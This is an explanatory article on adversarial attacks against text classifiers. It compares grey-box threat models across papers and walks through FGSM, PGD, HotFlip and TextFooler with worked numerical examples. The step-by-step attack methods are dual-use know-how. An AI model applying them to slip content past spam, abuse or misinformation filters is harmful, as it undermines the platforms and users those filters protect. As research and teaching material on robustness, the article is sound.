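# Grey-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and how sentiment models differ from image models under attack

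## Classifiers and adversarial examples in images and text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one category from a fixed list. Email services use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media companies use them to find abusive posts. A sentiment classifier labels a text, often a review, as positive or negative. Nearly all current text classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs agree with human labels on a collection of examples.

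In an adversarial attack, someone changes an input slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still give it the original label. The changed input is an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is the target model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify a picture. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

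Research on text followed from about 2017. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reversed a sentiment classifier's label by changing one word. The classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability, but when they replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% probability. An attacker may know everything about the target model, almost nothing, or some part of it. An attack with partial knowledge is called a grey-box attack.

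### From a review to a probability

A sentiment classifier turns a restaurant review such as "The soup was awful." into a prediction in four stages. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens in this review are "the", "soup", "was", "awful" and the full stop. Each token has a position in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The position is only an index, so token 4,000 does not express more positive sentiment than token 3,999.

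The second stage replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another. The third stage, the encoder, combines the five embeddings into a representation of the whole review. It takes account of word order and context, since "awful" and "not awful" should lead to different results.

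A final layer then computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for negative and −1.0 for positive. Then e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^−1.0 is 0.37, so the probability of negative is 7.39 / 7.76, or 0.95, and that of positive is 0.05. The classifier outputs "negative" because it has the higher probability.

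Four kinds of model recur in the research, and they differ mainly in the encoder. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and updates a running summary, using gates to control what it keeps. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the sentence, each of which detects a pattern in a few neighbouring words, and pools their outputs into one fixed-length vector. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes each token's vector from all the other tokens at once. Google pretrained it on a large body of text and published the weights, so anyone can add a final layer and train the result on labelled reviews. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can classify reviews without that extra training. The user puts the review in a prompt, asks whether it is positive or negative, and uses the answer as the label.

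The reviews come mostly from a handful of datasets. Yelp covers restaurants and other local businesses. IMDb contains long film reviews, averaging 208 words according to *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Rotten Tomatoes contains single sentences from film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) adds more detailed human labels to sentences from the same source, and its two-class version is called SST-2. Li and colleagues found BERT easier to fool on IMDb than on news items averaging 44 words, which they think is probably because a longer text gives the attacker more combinations to try.

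A digital image already consists of numbers, so an image classifier needs no vocabulary or lookup. Each pixel of a colour image has three brightness values from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels and is therefore 3,072 numbers. The network takes these numbers directly and, like the sentiment classifier, outputs one probability per class. If one of the values changes from 0.500 to 0.504, the result is still an image, and nobody will see the difference. The word "awful" can't be changed by 0.004 to give another English word. The standard definition of an adversarial example and the standard methods for finding one rely on being able to make small numerical changes.

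### The definition for images

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f(x) the class that the target model predicts, with f(x) = y to begin with. An adversarial example is an image x′ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y  and  d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures distance, and ε (epsilon) is a small limit that the researcher fixes in advance. The perturbation set contains all the images within distance ε of x, which are the changed versions that the attacker may use.

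The most common distance is L-infinity, the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, the L-infinity distance is 0.03. It would still be 0.03 if the attacker changed three thousand values by 0.03 each. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so all 3,072 values in an image may shift by up to eight brightness levels at once.

Researchers use the distance condition in place of human judgement. They do not normally show each altered picture to people, but assume that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give three definitions that depend on this assumption in different ways. An attack may have to change the model's prediction, produce a prediction that differs from the original label y, or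 produce one that differs from the true label of the changed input. The three are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and ε is small, but they can give different results for text. If "The soup was awful" is changed to "The soup was superb" and the classifier switches to "positive", the attack meets the first two definitions even though the new prediction is correct.

### The fast gradient sign method and its repeated form

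To find x′, the attacker usually changes the input to raise the loss while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training adjusts those weights to lower the loss on fixed inputs. The loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to do this in one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

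x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The gradient ∇L(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel separately at ε, so the method moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method to argue that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave linearly enough for many invisible changes to add up to a large one. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a change of ε in every input can shift the output by ε · m · n. With ε at 8/255 and m at 0.1, three pixels shift the score by 0.009, while 3,072 pixels shift it by 9.6. Recent measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fit the idea that the number of inputs matters. They took the same images at several resolutions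 and found that attacks needed less distortion as the resolution rose, although they leave open how much of this is due to geometry or the design of the networks.

A picture of three grey pixels is enough to follow the method by hand. Let x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.50), with the correct label "day", and let the target model compute the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 20(x₃ − 0.53)² − 0.55

The classifier outputs "day" if the score is above zero and "night" otherwise. The original picture scores 0.268. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, which at this point means darkening the first pixel and brightening the other two. With ε = 0.10, FGSM gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.60). The score drops to 0.048, so the output is still "day". The attack fails because the single step moves the third pixel too far. The score falls as x₃ rises towards 0.53 and climbs again after that, but the step takes x₃ to 0.60.

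Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. For the L-infinity distance, projection moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The example runs as follows with α = 0.04.

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score | Output |
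|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.268 | day |
| FGSM, one step of 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.048 | day |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.132 | day |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.028 | day |
| PGD, step 3, after projection | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.048 | night |

The third pixel changes direction at step 2 because its gradient has changed sign. At step 3 the first two pixels reach 0.38 and 0.32, and the projection returns them to 0.40 and 0.30. The final picture is within the same limit as the FGSM picture, and the model misclassifies it.

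The same gap appears in real networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured it on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. Both attacks used an ε of eight brightness levels. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the loss ended at nearly the same value every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, isolated worse cases could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

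Image classifiers remain vulnerable. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images but 0% under AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They judge that even networks hardened against attack are far less robust than human vision.

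### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Researchers report the strength of an attack in two main ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the target model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct inputs that the attacker turns into errors. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on image defences, justifies the second measure on the grounds that accuracy under attack also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack.

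Suppose a test set holds ten reviews and the classifier gets nine right. The attacker leaves the tenth alone, since it is already wrong, and fools the classifier on six of the nine. Three of the ten reviews are still correct, so accuracy under attack is 30%. The success rate is six out of nine, or 67%. With this definition each figure can be worked out from the other:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

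Clean accuracy is the accuracy before the attack. Here it is 90%, and 0.90 × 0.33 gives 0.30. Published results follow the same rule. Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that a BERT classifier had 92.1% clean accuracy on IMDb and 10.3% under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. They gave the attack's success rate as 88.8%, which is 1 − 10.3/92.1. Morris and colleagues gave only accuracies for an LSTM on SST-2, 77.3% before TextFooler and 2.2% after it, which imply a success rate of about 97%.

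Papers define these terms differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts every wrong output as a success, including inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, which would make the rate for the ten reviews 70%. In *TextDecepter* (2020), the success rate is the drop in accuracy, here 60 points. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" of 100 minus the success rate, which is 33% if the rate covers only the nine initially correct reviews. These figures all describe the same attack on the same ten reviews, so anyone comparing two papers has to check the denominators first.

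Accuracy under attack also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a model is robust on an input only if no permitted change fools it, and a failed attack does not prove that no such change exists. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. For text, the limits on the attacker can matter as much as the attack method. Li and colleagues let the attacker change at most 10% of the words in an IMDb review, choose from at most 50 candidates per word, and query the model at most 50 times the number of words in the review. This allows 10,400 queries for a review of average length, of which TextFooler used 488 on average against the undefended BERT classifier.

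## What a grey-box attacker knows

Besides limiting the number of queries, researchers have to state what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Researchers have used "grey-box" for very different attackers between these extremes.

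*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a range of grey-box attackers. One attacker might know the model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. Another might know both but lack the training data. According to NIST, it is also common to assume that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data and knows how the system turns raw inputs into numbers.

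Surveys define grey-box knowledge at different points in this range. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), which covers image models, gives as examples knowing the architecture but not the weights, and having similar training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) mentions knowing the type of features or the type of training data. In *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023), the attacker knows the architecture, the weights of some layers, or both. These definitions don't specify when the attacker has this knowledge, although timing is the main condition in one of the best-known grey-box attacks on sentiment classifiers.

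### Full access that ends before the attack

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) defines a grey-box attack by when the attacker has access to the target model. The attacker has full access while training a generator, a separate neural network that rewrites reviews. After training, the generator produces adversarial examples without querying the target model.

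The attacker needs full access to the target model during training, including its architecture and weights, because the generator's output goes straight into the target and the gradient of the loss flows back through the target to the generator. Xu and colleagues also multiply the generator's output by the target's embedding table, which ties the generator to the target's vocabulary. In their experiments, both networks learned from the same training set of about 407,000 Yelp reviews, so this attacker also has the training data.

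The idea came from image research. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN, a generator that adds small changes to pictures. They pointed out that FGSM needs the target's weights for every new picture, whereas a trained generator does not. They called their setting "semi-whitebox".

### A public encoder under a hidden classifier

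Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, study classifiers that developers build on a public pretrained model. They call the public model the teacher and the finished classifier the student. Their grey-box attacker has the weights of the teacher, which may be BERT or the public word-embedding table GloVe. The attacker does not know which layers the developer added, the weights of those layers, or the data the developer used.

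This attacker also has score access and can see the student's output probabilities by posing as an ordinary user, although the service may cap the number of queries or charge for them. The attacker sends all queries during preparation, before the attack begins.

The attacker knows the encoder's exact weights if the developer froze it, because the target then contains the same public weights that the attacker downloaded. If the developer fine-tuned the encoder, which means continuing to train it in small steps, the public weights only approximate the target's.

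With a frozen encoder, very little may remain secret. The simplest student that Pal and Tople describe computes w · f(x) + b, where f(x) is the encoder's output for the text x, w is a vector of weights and b is a single number. The smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights and outputs 768 numbers, so the developer's secret consists of 769 values. If the student converts its score to probabilities with the softmax function, then

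log( p(positive) / p(negative) ) = w · f(x) + b

Each query gives one linear equation in the 769 unknowns, so 769 suitable queries would in principle determine them all. The attacker would need precise probabilities and have to guess that the added layer was linear. Pal and Tople's attack does not work this way, but the calculation shows how close a grey-box setting can come to a white-box one.

### Probabilities without weights

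*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts text attacks by what the attacker can obtain from the target. An attack is white-box if it uses the model's weights, grey-box if it uses the output probabilities, and black-box if it uses only the final labels. In this scheme, a grey-box attacker can see the probabilities but knows nothing else about the model.

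Scores help an attacker because they show partial progress. Suppose that deleting "awful" from "The soup was awful." lowers the probability of the negative label from 0.95 to 0.60, while deleting "soup" lowers it to 0.94. An attacker who sees these scores can tell that "awful" matters more and work on that word. Labels alone wouldn't show this, because the label is negative both times.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. The attacker sees the classifier's scores and has the training data and a general description of the architecture (for example, that it is a BERT encoder with one further layer), but not the weights. The attacker may send any number of queries, but the benchmark records how many.

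Przybyła and colleagues chose this setting because they consider both extremes unrealistic for a social network's content filter. Companies rarely publish their filters and probably update them often, which rules out white-box access. They consider a black-box setting too restrictive because some information usually leaks and most developers adopt popular designs. This argument supports the assumption about architecture better than the one about data, because a company that keeps its filter private is unlikely to publish the posts used to train it. The data assumption matters a great deal, since an attacker who has the training data can train a surrogate model and query that instead, as often as necessary.

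### A known model behind a hidden defence

In image research, "grey-box" often describes what the attacker knows about a defence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tried to remove adversarial changes by altering each picture before classification, for instance by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of other pictures. Their grey-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defence.

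Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, define grey-box attacks differently, by what the attacker knows about the defence. MagNet places additional networks in front of a classifier to reject or repair suspicious pictures. The attacker always knows the classifier completely. In the grey-box version, the attacker also knows how the defence works, its training data and its training method, and lacks only its weights. Meng and Chen compare this to cryptography, where the method can be public as long as the key is secret.

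An attacker who knows the classifier but nothing about the defence is grey-box by Guo and colleagues' definition and black-box by Meng and Chen's. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) also uses "black-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the defence, and adds the clearer word "oblivious".

*Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists three definitions of a grey-box attack from image research. One is Guo and colleagues' version. In the second, the attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy but not the weights of either. In the third, the attacker knows the architecture, the data and the output labels but neither the weights nor the defence. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes an attacker who knows about the defence but not the network's architecture or weights, which is the reverse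 of Guo and colleagues' setting. Its own tests use Guo and colleagues' version, which it calls realistic, though it concedes that an attacker is unlikely to have the weights.

Meng and Chen's assumption is easier to justify than Guo and colleagues'. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain safe when the attacker knows its design and lacks only the key. Guo and colleagues use this principle to criticise other people's defences, yet their own grey-box attacker does not know the design. Both defences were later broken. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated Meng and Chen's in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported attacks that defeated Guo and colleagues'.

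### The settings side by side

The table compares six grey-box settings. A dash means the paper sets no explicit condition. None of the text papers lists the tokenizer separately, so the entries in that row follow from the other assumptions.

| What the attacker has | Xu and colleagues | Pal and Tople | Przybyła and colleagues | Li and colleagues (survey) | Meng and Chen | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
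| Architecture | Yes | Encoder only | General description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Encoder only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, in the experiments | No | Yes | No | Yes | — |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Yes, with the encoder | Often clear from the description | No | None (images) | None (images) |
| Scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the defence | Yes, without the defence |
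| Defence | — | — | — | — | All but its weights | No |
| Known when | While the generator trains | Encoder always, scores during preparation | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |
| Queries to the target | Unlimited in training, none afterwards | Limited in preparation, none afterwards | Unlimited but counted | — | — | — |

### Two names for TextFooler

The synonym-swapping attack TextFooler needs only output probabilities from its target model. The survey by Li and colleagues lists it as grey-box, while Xu and colleagues call it black-box. Under NIST's definitions, it is also black-box, because queries that return labels or confidences are a normal part of black-box attacks. The survey also lists as grey-box a 2018 attack by Gao and colleagues, although the title of their paper begins with "Black-box generation".

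The disagreement is about whether an output counts as knowledge of the model. NIST treats query access as a capability, separate from knowledge. If every customer of a service receives a probability, it is not inside information, so an attacker who uses it can still be black-box. The survey counts everything the attacker can use as knowledge, which usefully separates easier attacks from harder ones. Xu and colleagues recognise that difference too. They consider label-only attacks more realistic, since attackers see only the labels in most cases, but they call both kinds "black-box".

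Both classifications are consistent, but readers cannot tell from either name whether TextFooler could attack a service that returns only labels. TextFooler uses the model's scores to rank words, so it would need another way to rank them. The description "score access" makes this requirement clear.

In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) describe their attack as "Grey-box cum Black-box" and say that it requires no knowledge of the target. It tests altered sentences on surrogate models before using them on the target. Under NIST's definitions, it would be a black-box attack.

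### Whether an attack that needs the weights is grey-box

Chiramal and Soh object that Xu and colleagues assume complete access to the target during training, which is unrealistic because the weights of real-world systems are difficult to obtain. The objection is sound when an outsider attacks a classifier that a company keeps on its own servers.

However, developers who test their own models have the weights. NIST says the main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case and evaluate protective measures. Xu and colleagues' framework suits that purpose because it also trains a second copy of the target to classify the generator's examples correctly. The developer can deploy this more robust copy, which would be of no use to an outside attacker.

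Some outsiders also have the weights. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chiramal and Soh count more than 474 trained on IMDb reviews. If a company uses one of these unchanged, an attacker who identifies it can download the entire model.

These replies show that the setting is useful, but not that it is grey-box. Anyone with full access to a model can normally save a copy and run white-box attacks on it indefinitely. "No access afterwards" therefore describes what the generator needs, and the attacker may know much more. One version of Xu and colleagues' generator doesn't fully meet even that condition. It copies most words from the original review and rewrites only those that an LSTM classifier weights most heavily. That LSTM is one of their three target models, so the attacker must run each new review through a saved copy of it before altering the review.

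The time limit matters in some cases, such as when a contractor trains a generator on a company's computers but can't take the model away, or when the company later retrains the model. In the second case, though, the generator has learned to fool a model that is no longer in use.

NIST classifies attackers by what they know, not when they know it, so Xu and colleagues' attacker is at or very near the white-box end. Xiao and colleagues' term, "semi-whitebox", is a better description. "Grey-box" is still usable if the writer adds that the attacker has the full model during training and does not consult it afterwards.

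### Why results from different settings are not comparable

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN with three levels of access to the same image classifier, a Wide ResNet (a type of CNN) trained on CIFAR-10. They allowed the same size of change each time. With full access during training, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. The other two versions, both of which they call black-box, used a surrogate model trained to imitate the target's outputs. The success rate was 81.8% when the attacker kept querying the target with new adversarial examples and updating the surrogate, and 13.3% when the attacker trained the surrogate once, on ordinary pictures.

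No fixed correction can convert one of these figures into another. The two black-box versions differ by 68.5 percentage points on the Wide ResNet, but by only 6.7 points (94.0% and 87.3%) on one of the networks Xiao and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits. Knowledge of a defence can matter as much. Meng and Chen reported that accuracy under one strong attack was zero when the attacker knew the weights of the MagNet defence, and 80% when the attacker did not know which of several versions was running.

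Query counts and running times can also leave out the attacker's preparation. TextFooler has to query the target for every review it alters, whereas Xu and colleagues' trained generator needs no queries. But the generator's attacker has already had unlimited use of the target's weights, so the lack of queries does not mean that the attack needs less access overall. Xu and colleagues also report that their generator takes about a tenth of the time of leading alternatives, but this figure excludes the time spent training it. Pal and Tople's attack uses the same number of queries however many texts the attacker alters. If preparation took 1,000 queries, the average would be 1,000 queries per review for one review and one query per review for a thousand.

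Attack settings can't always be ranked from weak to strong, and papers disagree about where grey-box attacks belong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* places them below white-box attacks in power, whereas *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* says that in most scenarios they are stronger and transfer better. The second claim may be true of particular published attacks, but it can't be true of the best possible ones, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information. This reasoning only works when one attacker knows everything the other does. An attacker who has the weights but is unaware of the defence can't be ranked this way against one who knows the defence but lacks the weights.

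If one paper reports a 90% success rate and another reports 70% in a different setting, the gap could come from the attack, the target or the attacker's knowledge. To measure how much one piece of knowledge helps an attacker, researchers have to vary only that piece and keep the same target, test reviews, permitted changes and query limit.

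## Changing words instead of pixels

The permitted changes are hard to hold constant when the input is text. An image researcher sets one number, ε, which determines the set of allowed perturbations. Words have no such scale, so a text researcher has to decide which replacements to allow for each word. Zhang and colleagues point out that readers also notice small changes more easily in text than in pictures. The attacker also has to search through combinations of words instead of following a gradient.

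### The perturbation set for word substitution

Many attacks on sentiment classifiers replace individual words and keep the word order. For each word wᵢ, the researcher draws up a candidate set C(wᵢ), which contains the word itself and its permitted replacements. *TextHacker* (2022), for example, uses each word's nearest synonyms in an embedding table. The attacker picks one entry from each set, so the number of possible texts, including the original, is

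|C(w₁)| × |C(w₂)| × … × |C(wₙ)|

Suppose ten words in a 34-word restaurant review have eight replacements each, and the other 24 words must stay the same. Each of the ten words has nine options, counting the original, so the perturbation set contains 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, texts. At 100 queries per second, an attacker would need more than a year to try them all.

Researchers often limit the number of changed words as well. If the attacker may change between one and three of the ten words, the count falls to

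10 × 8 + 45 × 8² + 120 × 8³ = 80 + 2,880 + 61,440 = 64,400

The factors 10, 45 and 120 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three words out of ten. Trying all of these texts takes about eleven minutes at the same speed. With 50 replacements per word instead of eight, the same limit would allow about 15.1 million texts.

The size of the search space alone doesn't explain why text is difficult to attack. If an attacker can change each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to eight brightness levels, most of the 3,072 values have 17 possible settings. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. PGD can still find an adversarial example in a few steps because similar pictures usually get similar scores, so the attacker can use the gradient at one picture to choose the next. The eight replacements for "good" have no such order, and no text lies halfway between two of them.

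### Rounding an embedding to a word

A white-box attacker can compute a gradient for a word's embedding but can submit only text, so the encoder receives only embeddings from the model's table. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) explains that gradient attacks such as FGSM do not apply directly to text because a changed embedding does not necessarily correspond to a valid word.

One solution is to take an FGSM step from the original embedding and then choose the nearest real word. *TextBugger* (2018) uses this method as a baseline for comparison with its own attack. A vocabulary of three words with two-dimensional embeddings is enough to see the difficulty:

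good = (1.0, 0.2), decent = (0.7, 0.4), ginkgo = (−1.0, 1.5)

Suppose the review is "The soup was good." and the gradient of the loss at "good" is (−0.5, 1.0). The signs are −1 and +1, so a step of size s moves the embedding to (1.0 − s, 0.2 + s).

| Step size | New point | Distance to "good" | Distance to "decent" | Distance to "ginkgo" | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.25 | good |
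| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.70 | decent |
| 2.0 | (−1.0, 2.2) | 2.83 | 2.48 | 0.70 | ginkgo |

Any step smaller than 0.13 rounds back to "good". Steps from 0.13 to about 0.99 give "decent", and larger ones give "ginkgo". Repeating a small step, as PGD does, doesn't help if the attacker rounds each time, because every step of 0.1 starts again from "good". If the attacker rounds only at the end, they compute most of the gradients at points that don't represent any word.

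*RNN-Test* (2019) handles steps too small to reach a different word by multiplying the gradient by larger and larger factors and looking up the nearest word each time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) avoids rounding to the nearest word during the search by adjusting the probabilities of candidate words, which can change smoothly.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM sentiment classifier with a 10,000-word vocabulary. They chose replacement words by direction instead of distance. For each word they attacked, they looked for the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original's in the direction indicated by the gradient, comparing only the sign of the change in each coordinate. In the small example, "decent" and "ginkgo" tie under this rule because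 both have a lower first coordinate than "good" and a higher second one.

Papernot and colleagues fooled the LSTM on all 2,000 training reviews by changing about 9 words out of 71 on average. They did not require the result to be grammatical. One of their adversarial examples begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", where "Excellent" has replaced "I". They also attacked only training reviews, on which the model's accuracy was 100%, compared with 78% on new reviews.

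Changing embeddings can lead to more natural word replacements. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) finds the word with the largest perturbation and replaces it with the word that best matches that perturbation. In one review, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

### Estimating the effect of each replacement

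An attacker can avoid rounding altogether by considering only real words and estimating how much each would raise the loss. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this for every possible replacement with a single gradient computation. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing one token with another moves the 1 to a different position. For a model that looks up embeddings in a table, the estimated change in loss is

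(e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the two embeddings, and ∇L is the gradient at the old one. The dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The estimates for the two possible replacements of "good" are

- "decent": (−0.3, 0.2) · (−0.5, 1.0) = 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35
- "ginkgo": (−2.0, 1.3) · (−0.5, 1.0) = 1.00 + 1.30 = 2.30

HotFlip without constraints would therefore choose "ginkgo". The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the rate measured at "good". This is fairly safe for "decent", which is 0.36 away, but much less safe for "ginkgo", which is 2.39 away. Distance alone can also give a word the highest estimate. An unconstrained search therefore tends to favour words with unreliable estimates and very different meanings.

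*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) attacks translation models with gradient-based word swaps. In the French sentence for "Why do this?", the unconstrained attack replaced "why" with the French for "building". When the attack could use only the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table, it chose the French for "interrogate", which shows that these neighbours are not always synonyms.

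Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked models that read text character by character, but they also tested a word-level version on a CNN trained on SST. They allowed a replacement only if it met these conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the two embeddings was above 0.8. This measure depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.
- Both words had the same part of speech.
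- The original was not a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the".
- The two words were not forms of the same word.

In the example, "decent" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to "good" and passes, while "ginkgo" has −0.38 and fails. *OutFlip* (2021) builds similar conditions into HotFlip's optimisation problem, so the attacker chooses the word with the highest estimate from only the permitted words.

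HotFlip saves computation by estimating the effect of each word replacement instead of measuring it. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 34-word review has about a million possible single-word replacements, and measuring each one exactly would mean running the model about a million times. HotFlip runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient, then does simple arithmetic for each candidate. To change several words, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions after each change. With ten partial solutions and three changes, this takes roughly 30 forward and 30 backward passes.

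By changing one or two words, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the CNN had classified correctly. Their character-level attack fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles when allowed to change up to 10% of the characters. People can usually read a word with a wrong letter, so a character-level attacker can make many more changes without altering the meaning. A word-level attacker limited to a few synonyms may find no change that works, even with access to all the model's weights.

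### TextFooler step by step

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack that needs only the target model's output scores, whereas HotFlip needs its weights.

The attacker first submits the original review to get the probability of its correct label, then resubmits it once for each word, with only that word deleted. A word's importance is the drop in that probability when the word is missing. In "The soup was awful.", the drop was 0.35 for "awful" and 0.01 for "soup".

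If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the drop in the old one's. Suppose deleting "awful" lowers "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40 and raises "positive" from 0.05 to 0.60. The word's importance is then 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. This ranks words that can reverse the decision near the top.

After ranking the words and removing stop words, the attacker starts with the most important one and goes through the following steps:

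1. Find up to 50 synonyms with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in an embedding table designed for finding synonyms.
2. Remove synonyms with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining synonym into the review and compare the new text with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Discard any version whose similarity is too low.
4. Submit the remaining versions to the target.
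5. If any version changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability the most and move on to the next word.

Suppose three replacements for "awful" pass the checks. The target gives "negative" a probability of 0.93 with "horrible", 0.81 with "dreadful" and 0.72 with "lousy". None of them changes the label, so the attacker keeps "lousy", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "soup". If the probability of "negative" falls to 0.47 with "The broth was lousy.", the target labels the review positive and the attack succeeds.

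This search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices. The attacker never tests "dreadful" together with "broth", although the two might have worked better than the pair it found. Greedy search needs few queries. For the 34-word review, the attacker sends one query for the original and 34 for the deletions. Trying eight candidates for each of three words adds 24, for a total of 59. Going through all ten replaceable words would take at most 115 queries, compared with 3.5 billion for the whole perturbation set.

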